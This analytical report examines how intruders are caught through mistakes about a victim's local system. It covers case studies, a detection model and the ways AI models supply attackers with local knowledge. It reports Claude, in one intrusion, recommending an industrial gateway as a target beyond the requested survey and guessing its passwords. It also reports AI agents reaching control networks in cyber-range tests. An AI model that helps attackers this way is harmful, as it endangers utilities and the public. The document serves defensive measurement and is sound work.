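Payments to private parties are harder to classify. Bangladesh Bank used the account for international settlements, so thieves who knew its normal activity would have known how strange their orders looked. That knowledge might have helped them make the orders less conspicuous, but they would still have had to send the money to someone who would hand it over. The payments were therefore partly a mistake caused by not knowing the local system and partly a trace that well-informed thieves would also leave.

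### Sabotage that failed at the equipment

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, malware in the network of Ukrenergo, Ukraine's national grid operator, cut the power at a transmission station near Kyiv. Maschmeyer calculates that the lost supply, about 203 megawatts, was enough for some 600,000 Ukrainian households. Ukrenergo had learned from a similar attack on other companies a year earlier, and its staff switched to manual control and restored full power in 75 minutes. People first noticed the attack through the blackout, which the attackers had intended, so exposing it did not require a mistake.

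For years it was unclear why anyone would build such elaborate malware for such a short outage. Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, reported an explanation from Dragos, which had reconstructed the order of events from the malware and Ukrenergo's network logs. After causing the blackout, the attackers tried to disable four protective relays, devices that cut the power when the current becomes dangerous. Dragos concluded that the attackers expected engineers to rush to restore power without that protection and damage their own equipment. The resulting outage could have lasted weeks or months, but the attackers sent the relay commands to the wrong addresses.

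Dragos wrote in its summary of the reassessment that the attack on the relays "as implemented failed." Even with the right addresses, it might not have caused damage. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* quotes Dragos on the many other safeguards in electric transmission, and Greenberg mentions that the station may have had backup relays.

The kind of mistake is unclear. Dragos could not fully explain the wrong addresses, but Greenberg reported that the likely cause was a network configuration error, which would fit attackers who did not know a detail of the local system. SecurityWeek blames errors in the attackers' code, which would fit careless programming.

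UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) offers some support for each view. Researchers ran the malware in a simulated power grid and found bugs that kept it from working with some types of equipment. Its developers had written it without a specific target and relied on it to read settings from the system it reached. A 2022 version had its targets written in and no longer had the bugs. Alvaro Cardenas, who advised the researchers, thought the developers might have just had time to polish it, but added that "they also knew better what they were after."

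A bug that appears only with certain equipment is hard to classify because it is an error in the program but matters only at some sites. Developers who knew exactly what equipment Ukrenergo used could have tested for the bug, but would still have failed if they hadn't.

The effect of the mistake is clearer. It spoiled part of the sabotage without exposing anything. ESET, the security company that first described the malware publicly, had noticed the component aimed at the relays in 2017, but its purpose was unclear until Dragos's reassessment two years later. Attackers who understood their failure sooner would have had plenty of time to correct it.

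By contrast, failed sabotage did expose the intruders at a Saudi oil refinery in 2017. They had reached the plant's safety controllers, which shut the process down when conditions become dangerous, and were trying to reprogram them with malware that the security company FireEye named Triton. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. The owner then investigated and uncovered the attack (CircleID, 2017, citing FireEye).

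These intruders had a long time to study the plant. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attacks Another Victim* reports that Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, confirmed they had been in the network since 2014, or about three years. They had also worked out the proprietary protocol that the controllers used. FireEye researchers quoted by TechTarget said the attackers could have shut the plant down deliberately. Instead they tried several times to write code that would work in that particular plant, which suggested that they wanted something worse than a shutdown.

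The Triton attackers shut the plant down by accident, which they would not have done if they had known exactly how its controllers would respond. Triton therefore comes closer than the other cases to an error caused only by not knowing the local system. Poor programming may also have contributed, since FireEye linked the failed attempts to one of the attackers' own scripts.

The attackers had already made much the same mistake once without being discovered. In June 2017, two months before the shutdown that led to their discovery, they knocked a safety system offline. Julian Gutmanis, who was working at an oil and gas company in Saudi Arabia at the time, said that people had taken the outage for a mechanical problem.

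### A second phone on an employee's account

In 2020 intruders planted malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from the company SolarWinds, and used it to enter the networks of organizations that installed the updates, including FireEye. FireEye testified to Congress that it first identified the intrusion in late November while looking into a "peculiar alert." Someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for one employee's account. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye investigated this one. More than 100 employees then worked on the investigation almost around the clock and eventually traced the intrusion to a SolarWinds server.

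The intruders had been patient until then. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told senators they had spent several months in the network and might be active for three hours one day and then not for a week. Senator Mark Warner believed the whole campaign would still have been secret if FireEye had not reported it, according to The Record.

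The phone was the first thing FireEye noticed, but someone else may have noticed something earlier. A Commerce Department official testified that the department was one of the first federal agencies to identify a possible systemic compromise, though TechTarget noted that he did not say when the first signs appeared.

With a full description of FireEye's defenses, the intruders would have known that registering a new phone caused an alert. If they could not use the account without registering one, even an intruder who knew the defenses would have left that trace. If they had another way to reach the same goal, registering the phone was a local error. FireEye's testimony about the alert does not establish which was the case.

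The alert was useful partly because the account's real owner could say whether the phone was theirs, much as a supplier can answer a call-back. If a company has 3,000 employees who each replace their phone every three years, about 19 of them register a new one in an average week. At ten minutes per inquiry, asking all of them takes about three hours.

### Sorting the six cases

The Bangladesh Bank theft takes up two rows in the table because different checks stopped different payments.

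| Case | What somebody noticed first | Would perfect local knowledge have prevented the mistake or trace? | Effect on the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Overloaded computers | No | Exposed it and spoiled its purpose |
| XZ Utils | Slow logins and memory errors | Probably not | Exposed it |
| Bangladesh Bank, misspelled order | A wrong word in a payee's name | No | Stopped $20 million and alerted the victim |
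| Bangladesh Bank, other blocked orders | Many orders to private payees, or the word "Jupiter" | Partly | Stopped up to $870 million |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | The blackout, which was intended | Unclear, for the misdirected commands | Spoiled part of it without exposing it |
| Triton | An unplanned plant shutdown | Probably | Exposed it and spoiled its purpose |
| SolarWinds, at FireEye | A second phone on an account | Only if the intruders had another way | Exposed it |

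Only Triton fairly clearly involves a local error. This doesn't show that local errors are rare, because these cases are famous partly for the odd ways they were discovered, and undiscovered intrusions can't be examined. But owners can't assume that a hacker made a mistake because the network was unfamiliar. The best-known mistake in the Bangladesh Bank case would have looked just as wrong at any other bank.

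Attackers' general carelessness is no safer to rely on than their ignorance of the local system. Spelling checkers existed long before 2016, and a thief who used one, or had a language model draft the orders, would not have written "fandation." A programmer who tests code properly, or has an AI model do it, also avoids many of the defects that give malware away. The only signs in the table that survive both better local knowledge and better workmanship come from pursuing the goal itself, such as the need to pay somebody outside the usual list.

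### How much an attacker must know to cause physical damage

In Triton and the Ukrainian attack, the intruders reached the equipment but could not make it do what they wanted. Several political scientists argue that this is a general problem with physical sabotage.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued that weapons like Stuxnet are so complex to build that they favor strong states, and that defense is more feasible than people generally thought. Many people had instead taken Stuxnet as a sign that computer attacks would give weak states a cheap weapon against strong ones. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence indicating that Stuxnet took five years to develop, which supports Lindsay's point about complexity.

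Lucas Kello disagreed, believing that such weapons expand the harm states can do to one another without going to war. He and Lindsay debated the question in *A Cyber Disagreement*.

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defense to the defender, minus its cost. The costs depend on how complex each side's goals are and how well its organization manages that complexity. A Harvard Belfer Center policy brief based on her work attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly to their "relatively simple goals and the defense's poor management." Copying files is a simple goal, but making machinery fail in a particular way is complex and often costs the attacker more than prevention costs the defender. By her estimate, Stuxnet was relatively ineffective and probably cost its makers more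 than defending against it cost Iran.

Suppose sabotaging a pumping station is worth $1 million to an attacker, who must spend $200,000 on general tools and $900,000 on learning how the station works. The attacker would lose $100,000. If the cost of learning fell by a third, the attacker would gain $200,000, even though the station hadn't changed. Slayton's conclusion that physical attacks favor the defender therefore depends on the cost of learning about a plant as well as on the defenders' skill.

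Maschmeyer argues that attackers want speed, intensity and control but have to trade them against one another. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the target system and the consequences of manipulating it, and attackers can control only the parts of a system they have become familiar with. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, makes more mistakes and is more likely to cause something unintended. An attacker who wants a more severe effect needs deeper access, which takes longer to obtain and raises the risk of discovery.

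He tested this on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, which he attributes to Russian-sponsored attackers. He chose them because conditions favored the attackers, who shared much of the victims' language and culture and knew some of their technology. The fastest operation, against the election commission in 2014, took about two months to prepare. The attackers overlooked the commission's ability to restore its systems from backups, and the vote went ahead unhindered.

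The attack on regional power companies in December 2015 took 19 months. After the attackers gained access to the control systems, they needed another 14 months to learn how to operate them. They then cut power to 230,000 people, and staff restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. Unlike the backups, manual control was not necessarily something the attackers had overlooked. They had tried to prevent recovery by deleting data, but someone far away cannot stop an employee from using a manual switch, even if they know about it.

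All the affected companies had found signs of the intrusion months before the 2015 blackout, but none reported or acted on them. Maschmeyer credits the attackers' success mainly to luck rather than stealth.

The 2016 attack near Kyiv fits Maschmeyer's theory less neatly. The attackers spent 31 months on it, a year longer than on its predecessor, but achieved a shorter outage. He argues that they were also attempting something more destructive, so the extra time went into a harder task rather than better control. That is plausible, but with so few operations, most of them by the same group, it is hard to tell whether the difficulty of the task, bad luck or poor testing explains the result.

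Defenders can take only limited comfort from the theory because of NotPetya, a data-destroying program that spread by itself in 2017. Its makers spent about six months on it, aimed it at as many systems as possible and lost control of where it went. Of the five operations, Maschmeyer found that only NotPetya had a measurable strategic effect, because it damaged Ukraine's economy. Attackers have to know a plant well to break one particular machine in it, but if they don't care what they break or who owns it, they can do a great deal of harm while knowing very little about any of the victims.

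Other specialists doubt that the tradeoff limits attackers as much as Maschmeyer thinks. Jason Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's assessment ignored several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations can serve many purposes, but tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A later article in War on the Rocks acknowledged that US Cyber Command's operations often take weeks or months, but argued that this is because the organization was built for patient intelligence work, "not because the technology demands it." If that is right, the months in Maschmeyer's cases may include a good deal of waiting and administration, and so overstate how long it takes to learn a target.

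*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that scholars lean toward thinking computer attacks generally favor the attacker, but have not reached a consensus. It did not predict which side AI will eventually favor. Maschmeyer's theory suggests that attackers who learn faster could use the time they save to study a target more thoroughly and make fewer mistakes, or to strike sooner or attack more places. Those who strike sooner or attack more places may still make as many mistakes at each target as they do now.

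## Estimating how much detection depends on attackers' mistakes

Six famous cases can't show how often intruders give themselves away by not knowing the local system, but two annual reports cover far more intrusions. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours spent investigating incidents in 2025. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecommunications company Verizon, combines data from almost a hundred contributors on more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorized person.

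Neither company gives a figure for how many intrusions were detected because the attacker made a mistake, whether about the local system or anything else. Verizon's "Miscellaneous Errors" category, with 1,750 breaches, covers mistakes by the victims' own employees, such as sending a letter to the wrong person.

### Who finds intrusions, and how late

Mandiant records who first noticed each intrusion. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of its 2025 cases, up from 43 percent the year before. Third parties told them in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 percent. In ransomware cases, where criminals usually lock the victim's files and demand money, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44 percent of the time. Victims found 41 percent of those intrusions themselves, and third parties reported 15 percent.

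The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired for remote jobs under false identities. The overall median was 146 days in 2015, according to the security news site Fixed Intel. Better detection may account for much of the fall since then, but ransomware also shortens dwell time because attackers reveal themselves when they demand money.

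IBM's 2026 study found a much larger number, a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. That figure includes containment time, and a few very long intrusions raise a mean much more than a median. Suppose a company discovers five intrusions that lasted 2, 6, 11, 20 and 60 days. The median is 11 days and the mean about 20. If it then finds two more that lasted 300 and 400 days, the median rises to 20 and the mean to 114.

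The company in this example got better at finding intrusions, yet both of its averages got worse. Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the rise from 11 to 14 days is likely due to attackers getting better at evading defenses. That may be right, but the same rise would have occurred if defenders had uncovered more old espionage cases.

### How many discoveries local errors could explain

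Some victims learned of an intrusion because the attacker announced it, not because the attacker made a mistake. So mistakes about the local system can explain at most 86 percent of the discoveries in Mandiant's data, and at most 56 percent in ransomware cases. They may explain none, since every other discovery might have come from general carelessness or from a trace that even a well-informed intruder leaves.

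A tighter limit requires assuming that outsiders never learn of an intrusion through a local error. The limit would then fall to 52 percent, the share of intrusions that victims found themselves. The assumption is reasonable because most local errors happen inside the victim's network, where outsiders can't see them. But it could be wrong, since a bank or supplier may be the first to see a request that breaks the victim's usual routine.

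Even an exact count would overstate how much detection depends on these errors. Suppose an intruder opens a decoy file on Monday, and an alarm on outgoing traffic would have caught the same intruder on Thursday. Investigators would credit the decoy, although without it the company would still have caught the intruder three days later. They rarely have reason to work out what would have happened without the mistake.

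### Intrusions nobody finds

Verizon acknowledges that its data omits many breaches because the victims still don't know about them. In an appendix to its report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue lists what has to happen before a breach is included in the data: the attack has to succeed, somebody has to notice it, the record has to meet Verizon's standards, and one of the contributors has to have it. Some records may also describe breaches that never happened, because ransomware gangs invent victims and repost old thefts to look more successful.

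The missing intrusions are a particular problem here because they are not a random sample. Suppose there are 50 clumsy intruders and 50 accurate ones, and defenders catch 60 percent of the clumsy ones and 10 percent of the accurate ones. They catch 30 clumsy intruders and 5 accurate ones, so 86 percent of the intruders they can study are clumsy. If AI then made the clumsy intruders as accurate as the others, defenders would catch 10 intruders instead of 35. Many people would mistake this drop of more than two thirds in known intrusions for an improvement in security.

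Undiscovered intrusions also lower the limits. If one intrusion goes undiscovered for each one discovered, local errors expose at most 43 percent of all intrusions, rather than 86 percent.

Ransomware is a partial exception, because the attackers eventually reveal the intrusions that everyone else missed. Going by Mandiant's figures, victims or outsiders noticed about 56 percent of ransomware intrusions before the attackers contacted the victim. The true rate of useful detection is probably lower, since an employee who finds a server full of locked files also counts as having noticed the intrusion. But defenders who remove an intruder early may never learn that ransomware was coming, and those successes would not count as ransomware cases.

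Even when investigators find an intrusion, the evidence of the intruder's mistakes may be gone. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden access to a network, stayed for an average of 393 days, but many organizations keep logs for only 90. In an average case at one of these organizations, the logs from the first 303 days would be gone by the time anyone investigated. Those logs are the most likely to show mistakes about the local system, because intruders know least about a network when they arrive.

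### A simple model of detection through mistakes

A short formula can show how an attacker's accuracy and the defenders' attention combine. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose an intruder needs *n* steps to reach a goal and has a chance *e* of making a local error at each step, and defenders have a chance *d* of noticing each error. One step then exposes the intruder with probability *e·d*. The intruder gets through all the steps unnoticed with probability (1 − *e·d*)ⁿ, so the chance of detection is:

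1 − (1 − *e·d*)ⁿ

If an intruder needs 30 steps and makes an error at one step in ten, and defenders notice one error in five, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 percent. If an AI model supplies enough local knowledge to reduce errors to one step in fifty, the chance falls to 11 percent.

The defenders would have to notice every error to get detection back to 45 percent. Adding a separate alarm is more realistic. If it catches 38 percent of intrusions regardless of the intruder's mistakes, the probability that neither the alarm nor a mistake reveals the intruder is 0.89 × 0.62, or about 55 percent, which brings the chance of detection back to 45 percent.

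| Intruder and defenders | Steps (*n*) | Error chance (*e*) | Chance of noticing an error (*d*) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy intruder | 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Accurate intruder | 30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 11% |
| Accurate intruder, defenders notice every error | 30 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 45% |
| Accurate intruder, with a separate 38% alarm | 30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Accurate intruder who takes many more steps | 300 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 70% |

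The last row shows that an accurate attacker can still be easy to detect if it takes many steps. When *e·d* is small, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on *n·e·d*, the average number of errors that defenders would notice if the attacker completed every step. An attacker who makes a fifth as many errors per step can therefore take about five times as many steps at the same risk. Here the two attackers' risks are equal when the more accurate one takes about 151 steps. An AI agent that tries hundreds of things could be easier to detect than a clumsier person who tries thirty.

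Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also divide attacks into steps, but their models are far more detailed. They modeled nine kinds of attack and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts made estimates for one of the models, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. If the same is true of the simpler formula, people will find *n* harder to guess than *e* or *d*. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and that advice applies even more to a formula with three invented inputs.

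### Where the model fails

The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that each step is an independent chance of discovery. Suppose one organization in five notices every error and the other four notice none. The average value of *d* is still 0.20, but together they catch only 19 percent of clumsy intruders, rather than the 45 percent the formula gives, because further mistakes don't improve the chance of detection at the four that notice none.

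Defenders also watch some parts of a network less closely than others. Intruders in Mandiant's cases often worked on network devices that can't run ordinary security software, and on hypervisors, the programs that let one physical machine act as many separate computers. If the clumsy intruder takes 20 of the 30 steps where nobody is watching, defenders have only an 18 percent chance of detecting the intruder during the other ten.

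The error rate is unlikely to stay constant either, because intruders learn. The 70 percent figure for 300 steps assumes that the accurate intruder keeps making errors at the same rate. If the intruder makes none after the first 30 steps, the chance of detection stays at 11 percent, however long they remain in the network. A comparison between a fast AI agent and a slow human intruder therefore depends on whether the agent uses its extra steps to learn or repeats the same kinds of mistake.

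Staff also have to act on an alert before the damage is done. Criminals who specialize in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If staff leave a minor-looking alert until the next morning, a much more dangerous group may have been in their network all night. If they act in time on only half the errors they notice, the clumsy intruder's chance of being stopped falls from 45 to 26 percent.

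The separate alarm restores the lost detection only if it works independently of detection through attackers' mistakes. If it catches all the intruders whose mistakes would have exposed them anyway, the total is 38 percent, not 45. The two may also fail together if the same overworked analyst reads all the alerts. The alarm must also pass the full-description test.

### Estimating the numbers for one organization

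Guessing the three inputs gives a range too wide to use. If a network's owner thinks an intruder needs 20 to 100 steps, makes errors in 5 to 20 percent of them, and has a 10 to 30 percent chance of being noticed after each error, the chance of detection could be anywhere from 10 to more than 99 percent. In Verizon's appendix, Martin-Vegue calls an organization's own history the strongest evidence it has about its risk, and he also counts the results of hired testers as strong evidence.

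Past incidents show which kinds of error staff notice, but they give inflated values for *e* and *d* because they leave out the intruders who finished without anyone noticing their errors. Suppose many intruders like the clumsy one each attempt 30 steps, and investigators can reconstruct everything the caught ones did up to discovery. On average, the caught intruders got through 14 steps and made about two errors, one of which somebody noticed. An analyst who pooled their records would conclude that intruders make errors at 15 percent of steps and that staff notice 49 percent of those errors. Those values put the chance of catching a 30-step intruder at nearly 90 percent, when it is really 45 percent.

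An exercise avoids this problem because the testers can record every step, including the ones that nobody noticed. The testers should begin without a description of the network, and most of the staff should not know about the exercise. Afterwards, people who know the system go through the log and mark each mistake that a full description would have prevented. The number of these local errors divided by the number of steps is *e*, and the share of these errors that staff noticed at the time is *d*.

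The testers need a fixed rule for what counts as a step, such as each attempt to log in, open a file or change a setting. The exact rule matters little as long as everyone follows it. Splitting every step in two, for example, doubles *n* and roughly halves *e*, so the result barely changes. Mandiant recommends also measuring how long staff take to detect and respond to testers, which shows how many alerts the staff would have handled in time.

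Suppose four exercises produce 400 steps and 40 local errors, of which staff notice 8. The estimates are *e* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.20. Because there are only 40 errors, the true value of *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.35. Even if *e* and the number of steps are exactly right, the chance of catching an intruder who takes 30 steps is then between 26 and 66 percent.

A small organization can measure *d* more cheaply by making harmless mistakes on purpose. Once a week, at an unpredictable time, the manager of the invented water utility could have the contractor make a mistake such as trying to log in with a former employee's account. If somebody questions 10 of the 52 attempts in a year, *d* is about 0.19 for mistakes of that kind. The manager should vary the mistakes and where they happen, because staff may notice a strange login at the office but miss one at the pumping station.

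To find out how much detection depends on mistakes, the organization then needs to repeat the exercise as a full-knowledge test, with new testers and the same goal. Any alarm that still goes off probably doesn't depend on the intruder's ignorance of the local system. Suppose those alarms catch 38 percent of intrusions and the clumsy intruder's mistakes would independently expose 45 percent, for a combined 66 percent. An intruder who made no such mistakes would be caught only 38 percent of the time, so more than two fifths of the organization's detection would have depended on ignorance.

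Few organizations can run enough exercises to measure such percentages precisely, but even one pair of exercises will show which alarms stop going off. The testers' error rate also only approximates a real attacker's. Experienced testers may have seen dozens of similar networks, and an attacker using an AI model may make fewer errors than the testers, or different ones.

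## Judging how much local knowledge AI gives an outside attacker

An AI model reduces an attacker's mistakes only if it supplies something the attacker lacked. Suppose an intruder has just reached the office network of the invented water utility. Without any data from the network, a model can explain how small utilities usually treat water and how their controllers work. It can't yet tell the intruder that an undocumented computer from the 1990s connects the office to the pumping station, but if the intruder finds a list of the machines, the model may pick out that computer within seconds. If the first attempt to use the computer fails, the model can keep suggesting others for hours.

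The model has supplied general knowledge, interpretation, quick correction and patience. General knowledge replaces a local detail only where the owner left the system as the manual describes it. Interpretation, correction and patience make local details faster or easier to find, but the intruder still has to look for them. In the detection formula, general knowledge and interpretation reduce *e*, the chance of an error at each step. Correction mostly prevents an intruder from repeating an error, and patience increases *n*, the number of steps, which by itself makes detection more likely.

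### Rare products and public manuals

An attacker needs almost no local knowledge to use a controller that is connected to the internet and still has its default settings. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who were looking for such controllers. They based their AI-generated scripts on public information and refined them against particular controller models.

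General knowledge was not enough for the attackers. Siemens' manuals explain how a controller stores numbers, but not which number in one plant's controller sets the chlorine dose. The agencies believe the attackers were reading data from the controllers to understand each plant, so that they could later make changes that would disrupt it. The agencies gave no figures for how much expertise or time AI saves.

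Researchers at the security company Forescout had an attack that worked on one industrial controller, and they used AI to adapt it to another model from the same manufacturer. This took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. The adapted attack worked, but only because experts steered the AI past dead ends and false leads. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, they left the controller permanently unusable, which would have prompted an investigation in a working plant.

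Forescout expects the difficulty and cost of such attacks to make them less attractive than easier ones for now. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint is more worried. Attackers used to ignore equipment so rare that only a dozen examples might exist, but he argues that an attack that works on only one target is now worth the effort because it takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM." Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, also quotes Harry Thomas of the industrial security company Frenos, who thinks operators can no longer rely on obscurity for protection. Both men work for companies that sell security. Forescout's bill was almost 180 times Wieczorek's $3, but producing a working attack is much harder than having a model explain a manual.

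ZionSiphon, a program meant to sabotage Israeli desalination plants, appears to contain a language model's guesses about local details. To check that it had reached such a plant, the program looked for software and folders that do not exist, and it tried to change chlorine settings in files that do not exist either. Dragos concludes in *ZionSiphon* that a language model probably made up the names. The company estimates that a working version would take months of research into the particular plant, and probably an intrusion to collect the details.

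Darktrace, the security company that first published an analysis of ZionSiphon, thought the malware could have done real damage if a coding error had not made it delete itself. Dragos' view is more convincing, because the imaginary files would still not exist if that error were fixed.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares ZionSiphon with an intrusion at an Israeli food producer, where the attacker destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing a few settings. The article attributes the difference to engineering knowledge. Much of that knowledge is general and a model could have supplied it, since refrigeration textbooks explain what ruins a compressor. But the attacker also controlled the plant's real equipment, and so did not have to guess what was there.

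### Recognizing an important machine

Dragos found that in the Monterrey intrusion of January 2026, Claude identified the industrial gateway within hours. The attacker had asked only for a survey of the office network, but Claude recommended the gateway as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

Recognizing the gateway took general knowledge, because it was a commercial product with public documentation. Its presence on that server was a local detail, which the model learned only by exploring the network. Without the model, the attacker might have seen the same list of machines and overlooked the server with the gateway. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment."

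The attacker knew what the gateway was but did not get through it, because the password was a secret rather than a local detail. Claude guessed passwords based on the vendor's defaults and details about the utility. After two rounds of guesses failed, the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere.

Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly scripts that AI had written, and saw no new capability against industrial systems. The techniques were already public. Gambit, the security company that uncovered the wider campaign, found that the attacker had broken into several of the organizations by hand. A single intrusion can't show how often a model would overlook a gateway or mistake another server for one.

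Other attackers have used models after getting in. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI use at every stage of an attack, from choosing targets to causing damage. It picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so they may not be typical.

AI models in a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen went further than the Monterrey attacker had. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios on industrial systems unfamiliar to them. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. From a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

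Human attackers have usually taken far longer. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* gives an average of 185 days between the first signs of an attacker and an effect on industrial equipment. The two figures measure different things, because real attackers spend some of those months waiting or busy with other victims, and a laboratory is usually smaller than a plant. But defenders have had those months to notice the intrusion, and whatever time attackers spent learning the local system could shrink to hours.

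### Planning with the details supplied

In a study by Frenos, ten models were given information about possible industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, so they didn't have to search for it. They were then asked to work out the steps to a particular objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete attack plan.

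Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent, less than the 36.2 percent for the best foreign open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent. If every model made the same number of attempts, the strongest models each wrote about 227 successful plans out of 252, and the best American open-weight model wrote about 13.

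Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker frontier models lacked the skill or refused some requests. Thomas, also Frenos' chief technology officer, said the setup was relatively simple and better tools could have raised the scores.

In effect, Frenos applied the full-description test from the attacker's side. Its results show how well models can use local details once they have them, but not how easily an attacker could obtain them. A 90 percent success rate suggests that someone who steals a utility's engineering files may no longer need an engineer to interpret them. That makes it more important for the owner of the invented utility to keep the written description off the network.

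Frenos tested attack plans without carrying them out, so its test couldn't show whether an attack would set off an alarm or whether the equipment differed from its description. The plan behind the 2016 attack near Kyiv might have scored well in such a test, although the attackers then sent their commands to the wrong addresses.

### When a failed attempt costs nothing

In Monterrey, Claude kept correcting a 17,000-line program of attack tools. Dragos estimates that this work took hours instead of the usual days or weeks. A separate program for controlling the compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

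Correcting errors quickly helps an attacker only if they notice the error and can try again before anyone reacts. They can usually do this when a script stops with an error message. But a decoy file opens normally while triggering an alarm the attacker can't detect, so defenders can react before the attacker notices the mistake. Errors can be worse with industrial equipment, which may react badly to unexpected commands. Sabin notes that even a failed attack may interrupt an essential service, and the Triton attackers revealed their presence by shutting down a refinery.

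Patience is also most useful when failed attempts have no consequences. Thomas told Sabin that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience," since it needs no food or sleep. Long AI attempts are also cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, priced one long attempt at attacking a simulated network. The attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the same attack, which would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. None of the three models completed it, so their low prices don't make them good value.

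Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If failures have no consequences, a patient attacker will eventually succeed. If each failure has a one in five chance of getting the attacker thrown out for good, the attacker succeeds before being thrown out only about 36 percent of the time, however long they keep trying. An owner who locks an account after repeated wrong passwords is relying on failures carrying this kind of risk.

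A patient attacker can also move slowly, or copy data and study it elsewhere. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks and analyze large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. Defenders can notice the exploring and copying, but not the model's later analysis of the copied files, which may last weeks.

### Two simulated networks

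AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine all these abilities. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and taking it over requires 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network but has to discover the layout itself. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete "The Last Ones". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower". The most recent figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese open-weight model by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which the two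 institutes updated in August.

| Model | Date | Average steps of 32 on "The Last Ones" | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 | Never | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Not reported | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
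| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | After April 2026 | Not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | Never | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |
| Most capable US models | By August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | Not reported |

The best average rose from about 11 steps to 28.5 in nine months. The early failures on "Cooling Tower" were weak evidence of the model's industrial skill, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The open-weight results matter because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Kimi K3 then completed "The Last Ones" three months after the first model did.

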